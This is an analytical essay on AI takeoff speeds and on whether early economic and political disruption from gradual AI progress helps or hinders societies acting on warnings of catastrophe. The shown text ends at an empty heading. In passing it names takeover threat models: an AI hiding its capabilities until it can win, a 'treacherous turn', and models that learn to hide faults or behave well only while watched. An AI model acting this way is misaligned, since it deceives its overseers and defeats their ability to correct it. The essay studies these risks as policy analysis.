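# Early disruption from gradual AI progress and its effect on acting on warnings

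## What gradual takeoff means and why it brings disruption forward

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long this would take. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, so it could begin and end in a society much like the present one. A gradual takeoff, often called a "slow takeoff", lasts years, and weaker systems transform the world before the most dangerous ones exist, changing what companies pay people to do and what armies can do.

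The speed of takeoff affects whether societies could act on a warning. A warning here is evidence, such as an incident, a test result or expert testimony, that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. A gradual takeoff leaves more time for such evidence to appear, but AI will already have disrupted the societies that must respond to it. A minister who reads an alarming test result, for example, may also have to respond to a million newly unemployed voters.

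### Two ways to measure a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the chapter "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" starts the clock when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult. The clock stops at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom sorted the possibilities by what people could do in the meantime:

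- In a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, they could train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties.
- In a moderate takeoff, over months or years, they would have to make do with the institutions and tools they already had.
- In a fast takeoff, over minutes, hours or days, everything would depend on preparations already in place.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, measured takeoff by the world economy instead. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted a slow takeoff and gave a test for it: world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, as he pictures it, annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

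Annual growth rates show how fast this growth is more clearly than doubling times do. If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year, which gives the following rates.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% | 1.3 times the starting level |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
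| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

Growth does not have to be steady to pass the test. Growth of 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in four successive years also compounds to slightly more than a doubling.

Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes world growth rates of 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, 1.9% by the end of the 19th century, and an average of 2.8% in the 20th. The growth rate therefore rose less than sixfold over that whole period. Going from 2.8% to 19% would be an almost sevenfold rise, and 19% is only the first stage of the takeoff that Christiano calls slow. The human workforce cannot double in four years, so nearly all the extra output would have to come from machines, or from people whose work had been transformed by machines. The world economy would grow as much in those four years as it would in about 25 years at 2.8%,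 and growth would then speed up further.

The word "slow" is a poor guide to how long a takeoff would last. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

The two measures can also give different results for the same events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that capability could advance rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. The blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a related case, in which AI improves gradually for years but makes up so small a part of the economy that economic output hardly changes until AI is close to transforming everything. Such a takeoff fails Christiano's test even though engineers saw it coming the whole time. Gradual progress in capability therefore leads to early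 disruption only if the weaker systems are useful enough and people adopt them quickly enough.

### Why weaker AI might change the world first

Christiano expects early disruption because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which is easier to build. That slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Applying the same reasoning to the AI before it, and repeating this several times, implies a series of earlier systems, each less powerful than the next but still a large shock to the world.

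Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a fast takeoff since the 2000s, replied line by line to Christiano's essay in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano concludes that by the time the most powerful systems arrive, "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people are probably alarmed.

Yudkowsky accepts the first step, but only in a sense that makes it almost useless. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky rejects the second step outright, because a precursor can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but which has had nowhere near 10% of the human impact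 on the planet.

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee comparison was that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so large and easy gains in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful, so they will pick up easy gains as they find them. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thought the comparison should not count for much in either direction. That seems fair, since it is one example and the two sides draw opposite lessons from it.

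A more mundane but stronger objection to early disruption is that AI must be adopted before it can upend the economy, and adoption depends on regulators, employers and courts. In Yudkowsky's example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Self-driving cars need government permission to use the roads, but an AI that wants to destroy humanity does not need permission, and it may also hide how capable it is until it can win. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ends.

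On this view, dangerous AI gets around the same frictions that hold back weak AI. The argument doesn't dispute Christiano's claim that capabilities will grow gradually, but it implies that this growth would have much less visible effect on the economy. Christiano was never certain that progress would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of the debate.

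### Sooner than what?

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world "sooner". Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to arrive later, counting from today. The effects come early only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, and Yudkowsky's point was that the two sides don't share a fixed date for that moment.

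Two invented histories illustrate how gradual takeoff brings disruption forward. In the first, the economy grows at its usual pace until 2034, when a laboratory builds a superintelligence and everything changes within a week. In the second, growth begins to climb in 2035, passes 19% a year in 2038, and superintelligence follows in 2042. Disruption starts a year later in the second history, but that is seven years before superintelligence, whereas in the first it starts only once superintelligence arrives.

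Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* overlays the two growth curves and shows the "slow" line higher at every point, but the comparison assumes that both curves reach the top at about the same date, which Yudkowsky denies. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take fewer calendar years on average, because AI begins to speed up AI development early on instead of only at the end. That would also favour Christiano's view. Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp".

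For the problem of acting on warnings, what matters is the condition of the world when the dangerous systems arrive, so the relevant measure is how far disruption precedes superintelligence. By that measure, a gradual takeoff that passes Christiano's test does bring disruption forward. Yudkowsky's doubt about whether weak AI will disrupt much of anything bears on this conclusion, though his complaint about the word does not. Calendar dates matter separately because they determine how many years remain to prepare.

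### More evidence, worse conditions for using it

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call this kind of upheaval turbulence, when change is so fast and large that agreements weaken, planning becomes harder and rules fail to keep pace. They expect it to be worse between countries than within them, partly because international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to design and put into effect. In a four-year doubling, the response time, meaning the time institutions need to agree on a measure against the danger and put it into force, could take up the entire four years.

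Many people nonetheless think a gradual takeoff is safer. Their reasoning, called the continuity argument, is that if AI improves gradually, its problems show up early, in weaker systems that can do only limited harm. Developers and governments then have time to fix those problems before much stronger systems arrive.

A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes this case and describes the growth of capabilities in a slow takeoff as steady and manageable. The same passage suggests that the economy might grow by 10–30% a year, doubling every two and a half to seven years, before growth accelerates further. The continuity argument depends on institutions still being able to use the extra time to manage such rapid change, and it is far from obvious that any could.

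In a gradual takeoff, capable systems are in use for years, which produces both the warnings and the disruption. The disruption could make societies less able to act on the warnings or more ready to act, or it could come too late to affect their response.

Bostrom described the first two possibilities in 2014. He wrote that turbulence in a moderate takeoff might impede a well-composed response, or it might make possible more radical solutions than calmer times would allow. In his example, cheap digital workers fill the labour market over a few years. Laid-off workers protest, and governments raise unemployment benefits, guarantee every human citizen a living wage or put special taxes on employers who use the machines. These measures are drastic by present standards, but they all concern income, and none would directly stop a laboratory from building something more dangerous. Disruption can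 therefore make a society much readier to act on AI in other ways while leaving it no readier to act on the warning.

Yudkowsky doubts that alarm would help much. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, he observed that the world was in some sense freaking out, but politicians were not even discussing measures he thought obvious, such as a scramble to build more vaccine factories.

The world would be calm before a fast takeoff, but it would get few warnings or get them late. In Astral Codex Ten's account, conventional wisdom in such a world still puts transformative AI thirty years away, and researchers have to prepare their safety methods without first trying them on slightly weaker systems. Bostrom thought it possible that nobody would notice anything unusual until it was too late. The warning period, the time between a clear warning and the catastrophe it points to, might last a few days,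 or there might be none. Parliaments and regulators would be working well, but they would have little besides theory and forecasts to act on.

A gradual takeoff therefore provides more warnings than a fast one, but worse conditions for acting on them. We would come closest to having plentiful warnings in a calm world if capability climbed steadily inside laboratories while the economy barely changed. Even then, the public would depend on the laboratories to report what they were seeing.

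To argue that early disruption makes a gradual takeoff the more dangerous kind, one must therefore show that the turbulence does more harm than the extra years and evidence do good, not just that it slows governments down. The claim that turbulence is worth reducing is easier to support, since a gradual takeoff with less of it would, other things being equal, be better than either a turbulent gradual takeoff or a sudden one. Bostrom and colleagues accordingly list "non-turbulence" alongside safety among the things that AI policy should aim for.

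## The view that gradual progress gives societies time and reason to act

Early writing on takeoff was mostly about which speed was more likely, but in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord considered which speed was preferable. They favoured a gradual takeoff, and later versions of the continuity argument largely rely on the same reasons.

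### More research, on the right systems

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that much of the safety research of their day might turn out not to apply, because researchers did not know what form advanced AI would take. In a gradual takeoff, researchers could study systems much like the ones they had to make safe, which might make their work several times more valuable.

The two authors expected a bigger gain from the spread of concern. Once the danger looked imminent, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for climate change work, and the amount of safety work might grow to perhaps hundreds of times everything done before. If each year of work is worth three times as much and there is two hundred times as much of it, the total is worth six hundred times as much. This figure overstates the benefit, because the two-hundredth team will repeat much of other teams' work.

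Some research also has to proceed one step at a time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the amount of extra work would outweigh this limit, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for successive steps. But if a method for controlling very capable AI takes six years of successive discoveries and the takeoff lasts five, hiring more researchers may not produce the method in time.

They also argued that a gradual takeoff would spread power more widely. Companies that developed advanced AI commercially would probably license copies of it, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether this was good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while and make the world less vulnerable to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its makers.

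They advised people to push for a gradual takeoff but to focus their safety research on a fast one, because few others would be working on that case and each contribution would count for more. They valued time so highly that they even considered favouring neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such AI would be harder to understand and control, but the same difficulty might slow its efforts to redesign itself.

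Companies would do much of the extra safety work for commercial reasons. If weaker systems mislead customers or ignore instructions, developers have to fix those problems to sell the systems, and the simpler safety techniques become ordinary engineering. People who worry about catastrophe would then be a small minority of those working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They would help most by working out which problems industry was going to neglect.

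Customers reward companies for fixing the problems customers can see. People could tell that Facebook's news feed favoured clickbait, so the company had a reason to change it. It had no such reason to fix any harm that nobody traced back to the feed. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on human approval can teach it to hide its faults, and each round of fixes then leaves behind the ones that are hardest to detect. Commercial pressure should therefore do a lot to improve everyday reliability, but much less to fix an AI that behaves well only while people are watching.

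### Trading time now for time later

OpenAI built its strategy around the continuity argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company added that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing products helps safety.

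Altman also thought it safest for takeoff to start soon. Two outsiders who did not fully accept this view made the strongest case they could for it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), arguing that takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it begins early. Only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most openly supportive of safety work, so they could slow down together more easily than a larger and more mixed group could later. Developers also had little spare computing power. If they paused for long, hardware would pile up, and progress might jump suddenly when they resumed.

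Suppose a year during takeoff is worth *w* times as much as a year before it. Then giving up *b* years before takeoff to gain *d* years during it is worthwhile if *w* × *d* > *b*.

The post gives three reasons for thinking that *w* is large. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate in response to what has already happened, and people adapt to AI by living with it. One reader guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, in which case pausing is worthwhile only if *w* is below 2. Another put *w* at about ten for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth about thirty ordinary ones, five times the six months gained by pausing.

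Both numbers are guesses, and *w* may differ between groups. A year of takeoff could be worth ten ordinary years to a laboratory with a powerful model to study, but less than one to a parliament that is also dealing with mass unemployment. Since better regulation is one of the post's three reasons, the argument depends on *w* being high for parliaments too.

Another reader objected that nobody can choose a gradual takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries will certainly shorten the time before takeoff, but it may not make the takeoff any longer. Altman expected even a transition that began slowly to move quickly in its final stages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI had not made clear what pace it expected.

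OpenAI now wants developers to agree to make progress gradual. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

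On the same day, Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is useful to engineers securing a model, but few legislatures could pass a law in that time.

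### How disruption could make action easier

Visible progress gives people information and might also change what they are willing to do. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume people will not pay attention. In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and do not expect one to lead to many more. The virus would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

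Barnett agreed with Schubert. He pointed to the burst of government activity on AI in 2023, when the technology had hardly affected the economy, and predicted that rules would get stricter as AI spread. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

Disruption also gives people a personal stake in AI. Someone who ignores a forecast about superintelligence may care a lot once AI does half of their job. Public worry has held back human gene editing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe, though most of the people who worried weren't thinking about human extinction. Workers who fear for their jobs, parents who distrust chatbots and victims of AI-assisted fraud could form a far larger coalition than the people who worry about catastrophe.

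Institutions might gain practice as well. Jan Kulveit, who left alignment research for a year to work on COVID-19, argued in *Hinges and crises* (2022) that a crisis can open a policy window, making previously unthinkable policies possible. During the pandemic, Western governments closed their borders completely, ordered people to stay at home for long periods and made unconditional payments to large parts of the population.

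Kulveit thought COVID-19 was a useful comparison for a gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still act, and a poor one for a takeoff lasting hours. He also noted that people failed to use many of the opportunities the pandemic created. Using such opportunities may depend on having a policy proposal "in the drawer", experts ready to advise and contacts in the right places.

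Kulveit and Leech (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, proposed preparing all three. During the pandemic their own group, Epidemic Forecasting, advised legislators and international bodies, but it was short of project managers and its members had never trained together. The proposed team would have 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice, who would train together for 7 to 14 days a year. A dormant organisation would already have legal status and funds, and a staff member would monitor world events for a clearly specified trigger.

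Such a reserve would suit a single emergency better than a takeoff. A doctoral student can put a thesis aside for a few months, but a four-year doubling of the world economy would require people to give up their other work altogether. After the first year, almost any sensible trigger for calling on the reserve would be met constantly.

Familiarity with AI could also make people less alarmed. The blog post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that gradual adoption will probably lead people to dismiss concern as alarmist, because each more capable system that causes no catastrophe is some evidence that the next will not either. A society that depends on AI will be reluctant to give it up. The public may not see how far AI has come, either. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it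 "immense". Familiarity probably reassures people while AI works well and alarms them once AI harms them. A labour shock would certainly alarm them, though mainly about their jobs.

### Do these arguments assume calm?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord implicitly assumed that society would stay calm as AI progressed. In their account, public concern grows and leads to more safety work, as if no other crisis were competing for attention or money. By one of their definitions, takeoff ends when AI does almost all economically productive work, but they did not discuss what happens to the people who used to do that work, or to the governments those people elect.

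Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt no longer assumed this. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), he wrote that during a takeoff the world may feel "highly energetic and unstable", and argued that the risk of nuclear war will rise. States keep agreements partly because others can punish them later for cheating. A country about to pull far ahead has less reason to fear punishment, and a rival that sees this coming may attack while it still can. Faster progress also means states have more secrets about their strength, and leaders under stress may misjudge what they do know.

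After dropping the assumption of calm, Cotton-Barratt still thought that a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, now with the added reason that slower change is less destabilising. He was warier of temporary pauses, which could make the period after them more explosive.

OpenAI also recognised that AI could cause disruption, but treated it only as a harm. Altman wrote in 2023 that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if harms such as economic disruption or an unsafe race came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 OpenAI listed societal disruption as one of three broad kinds of failure. OpenAI did not consider in either document that disruption might also reduce the benefits of a gradual transition by leaving institutions less able to learn from it. The post on short timelines mentions destabilisation only to say that a fast takeoff would leave society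 no time to respond to it. Barnett expected regulators to adapt as evidence accumulated, but did not consider what else they would be dealing with.

Christiano expects powerful AI to emerge in a world already in upheaval, and Kulveit's argument starts from a crisis. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) suggests how large the upheaval could be. It argues that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. For comparison, the first television broadcasts came a century before ChatGPT.

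If gradual progress disrupts society, the arguments about research are weakened least. A laboratory can study a powerful model almost as well in a recession as in a boom, unless it loses its investors or a war cuts off its supply of chips. The forecast of hundreds of times more safety work is less secure, because governments and donors would have to fund that work while their other expenses were rising. The argument about widely spread power is weakened most, because it relied on preserving something like the existing balance of power, and Cotton-Barratt later warned that a takeoff could upset that balance.

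The argument about regulation depends on how much turbulence slows governments down. Suppose a government needs two years to respond to a warning in calm conditions, and a gradual takeoff gives it three years' warning. If turbulence delayed the response by up to a year, the government would still finish in time, but any longer delay would make it too late. If a fast takeoff gave only one month's warning, even a government in calm conditions would respond too late.

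### Concern about AI may not become action on catastrophe

The main objection to this view is that a public alarmed by AI may demand rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe. As examples, readers of Barnett's essay noted that China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and that the European Union drafted its AI Act before catastrophic risk had become a widespread concern. Even China's standard for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, does not focus on catastrophic risks.

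President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included provisions that seemed to reflect fear of catastrophe. Several readers credited these to years of organised effort by people in AI safety. If they were right, general concern does not by itself lead to action on catastrophic risks.

Barnett shared part of this worry. He was confident that governments would regulate AI but feared they would do it hastily and badly. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It made bypassing copy protection illegal even where the copying broke no law, and critics say it discouraged research on computer security.

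Badly aimed rules could still help, even unintentionally. If governments taxed employers heavily for replacing workers with machines, as in Bostrom's example, developers would earn less and might build the next model more slowly. But a law that kept AI out of offices while leaving laboratories free to train stronger models would weaken the continuity argument, because the public and regulators would learn little from the weaker systems and then face a bigger jump in capability. The post on short timelines makes a similar point about developers that hold back their models.

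Concern may also fade too soon. A reader of *Hinges and crises* cited a 2020 essay in which Sammy Martin argued that governments and individuals react to danger more strongly than many had expected, but cannot sustain that reaction once the threat no longer looks imminent. Rules against catastrophic AI would have to last through years without a disaster.

But laws can outlast the fear that produced them. Kulveit and Leech give the example of the rule requiring airport passengers to take off their shoes, which stayed in force long after the attempted bombing that prompted it. A law passed during a labour shock could likewise keep restricting dangerous training runs long after the public had turned back to wages and jobs, but only if it included those restrictions.

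## The view that disruption comes first and weakens the response

The continuity argument treats the extra years of a gradual takeoff as years in which institutions can act. A rival view holds that AI will have weakened those institutions by the time they need to act. Several writers supply parts of this view, which fit together as follows:

1. Gradual progress brings large effects on work, politics and security before the most dangerous systems exist.
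2. Those effects strain people's attention, their trust in experts and institutions, and their willingness to cooperate.
3. Acting on a warning takes attention, trust and cooperation.
4. The extra time that a gradual takeoff provides is therefore worth less than it seems.

Acting on a warning takes attention, because officials have to study it before they can decide what to do. It also takes the public's trust, because most people cannot check a laboratory's test results and the proposed measure will usually impose a burden now to prevent a harm nobody has seen. Cooperation matters because a company or country that stops alone may just lose its lead to a rival, though a government with all the leading developers on its territory could manage without a treaty.

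The conclusion is modest, since years can be worth less than they seem and still be worth a great deal. The premise that large effects will come first can be disputed. Yudkowsky argues that regulation and slow adoption will hold back weak AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI could become very good at narrow tasks such as optimising software, and so speed up AI research, without improving as quickly at the broader work that most of the economy depends on. Society might then change little before dangerous systems arrived. If the large effects do come first, the argument depends on how they would weaken a response.

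### Late rules and outdated agreements

According to Bostrom and colleagues, turbulence could make good rules outdated and also lead legislators to rush through bad ones. Avoiding both problems is hard because a rule goes out of date while the legislature works to get it right.

Suppose a proposed law would require safety tests for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, if the law takes two years to pass, developers will be able to match a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the computation, and the law will not apply to the new model.

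Bostrom and colleagues add that countries have less shared culture to rely on when agreements between them come under strain. They also describe how AI could upset the distribution of wealth and power that agreements rest on, by concentrating wealth and power in fewer hands or by reshuffling them so that a country's or company's present rank is a poor guide to its future one. They claim only that extreme versions of these changes are more likely during an AI revolution than in ordinary times, not that either change is likely.

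Reshuffling makes it hard to write an agreement that lasts. If two countries agree to hold equal numbers of advanced chips, and one of them then finds a way to do ten times as much with each chip, both are still keeping the agreement, but it no longer protects the other country. A country that expects to gain from such discoveries has a reason to put off signing an agreement.

Concentrated power could slow a response or speed it up. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in office without support from the public or wider elites. Such a regime could ignore a frightened public, but it could also shut down a laboratory quickly if its leaders believed the warning.

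### Decisions at human speed

*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* asks readers to imagine the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War, including the atomic bomb, would last about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the group would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

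If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But people do not think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. In a tenfold speed-up, a parliament elected for four years would have to deal with forty years' worth of new technology. In a second version of the thought experiment, the century therefore keeps its normal length, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

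A warning about dangerous AI would be one of many urgent matters. The same work predicts that governments will face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, on subjects from new weapons to the rights of digital beings. AI advisers could help, but the work predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast governments can make good decisions.

Warnings of catastrophe also take more thought to assess than most claims that reach a minister. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% of 2,358 pairs on employment.

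The disputes over existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. A minister can see from a single table that unemployment has doubled, but no such table would settle their dispute.

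Koçak and colleagues warn that when people do not understand the basis of a disagreement, policy follows swings in attention instead of new information. Their evidence comes from podcast guests, and they did not study institutions under stress. Still, their work suggests that an overloaded legislature would find a warning about catastrophe especially hard to judge.

### Unemployment, dependence and complacency

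Unemployment could damage trust and cooperation more directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses it to explain second-order risks, which arise from people's reactions to an earlier effect. In Chin's example, AI automation causes mass unemployment, and people's reactions lead to political instability and societal breakdown. Chin does not estimate how likely this is. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and some accounts of the Arab Spring list youth unemployment among its causes.

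How much a labour shock destabilises a country will depend on its institutions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because of its tradition of workers' rights and social security, and that the Chinese Communist Party may be able to manage AI's effects more tightly because it controls the economy. These differences could reduce unrest in some places but make cooperation harder, because a treaty needs several governments to be ready at the same time, and a labour shock might bring down one government while another was still benefiting from AI.

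Unrest could also undo preparations. An AI safety office that took five years to build may not survive a change of government, and the industry may have changed since the office drafted its policy. People who have thought hard about the underlying problems can take that knowledge elsewhere, so general understanding would probably remain useful longer than any one organisation or bill.

Dependence on AI would create organised opposition to restricting it. Jedlička imagines AI companies' employees, service firms and infrastructure providers joining AI entrepreneurs in a well-funded "AI-loyalist" bloc with a shared interest in expansion. People who know AI mainly through lost jobs or lost control over their lives might form an opposing bloc. If a test then showed that a new model was dangerous, many people would probably judge the result by whether it helped their side.

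Gradual progress may itself encourage complacency by offering no obvious moment to check for danger. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, likewise checked whether collisions in their new accelerator could be catastrophic. Each project had an obvious deadline for its check. Both reviews were reassuring, so we don't know whether either project would have stopped after an alarming or uncertain answer.

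A gradual takeoff may have no such moment, because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, which caused no disaster. Suppose developers take 20 steps and each carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, though each step alone looks fairly safe.

People may also stop checking systems that are usually right, as most of us do with calculators. An AI's occasional, subtle mistakes could then go uncorrected for a long time, but the continuity argument relies on people noticing such mistakes in weaker systems. Both kinds of complacency would weaken that argument even without economic turbulence.

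### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers what happens when the mechanisms above combine. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence pursuing a harmful goal, causes the catastrophe.

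Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part, perhaps with a fault in an AI model that other systems rely on, and spreads to others. Effects in the economy, politics and the military then reinforce each other. Past some threshold, a small further shock is enough to push the whole system into a different state.

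Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have kept a universal basic income from working as intended. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

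An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to restore order together, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The pace of disruption matters in such a process, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 15 with each shock and regains 10 each year. After four years, it has 80 points left if there is one shock a year, but only 20 if there are two. A blackout that removes 25 points would then destroy the society with 20, although it could easily have survived the same blackout at the start.

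In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the accumulated disruption is itself the catastrophe, so no superintelligence appears. The argument about warnings depends on a weaker claim, that disruptions together reduce a society's ability to respond. A society with 20 points left might avoid the blackout and still be unable to agree on halting a dangerous training run.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating the critical thresholds to later work. She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it is little evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

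For risks that accumulate, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. She would combine it with central oversight of advanced AI development. The network could detect falling resilience before it ran out, but governments would still have to act on its findings.

### Would people just let it happen?

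Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios like Kasirzadeh's leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People have organised against the effects of new machines before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than those workers were.

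Some opposition is already slowing AI's expansion. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. People who object to a data centre near their homes can slow the growth of computing power even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

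Jedlička would object to the resilience example's fixed recovery of 10 points a year, because a society that notices it is getting weaker may repair itself faster or stop the shocks at their source. This criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance. In her account, though, governments respond to that resistance with more surveillance. Jedlička and Kasirzadeh therefore disagree mainly about whether resistance would limit AI's harmful effects or worsen them.

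The historical examples do not settle this. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often brief, and Jedlička accepts that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

Jedlička's most useful idea for the problem of warnings is "social singularity". This is a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI reaches some decisive threshold. The change must be powerful enough to redirect AI's development or governance. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound.

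Yudkowsky's objection does not address this cause of early disruption. Even if regulators and cautious employers kept weak AI from changing the economy much, expectations of stronger AI could still cause disruption first, by leading students to abandon threatened professions and governments to rearm.

Jedlička thinks such an upheaval could curb AI before it reached the threshold, but that AI could also reach the threshold despite the upheaval, while people ignored the warnings. Jedlička does not estimate how likely either outcome is. Expectation alone would be enough to start the upheaval, but not to direct it at dangerous training runs.

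### Less safe than hoped, or less safe than a fast takeoff?

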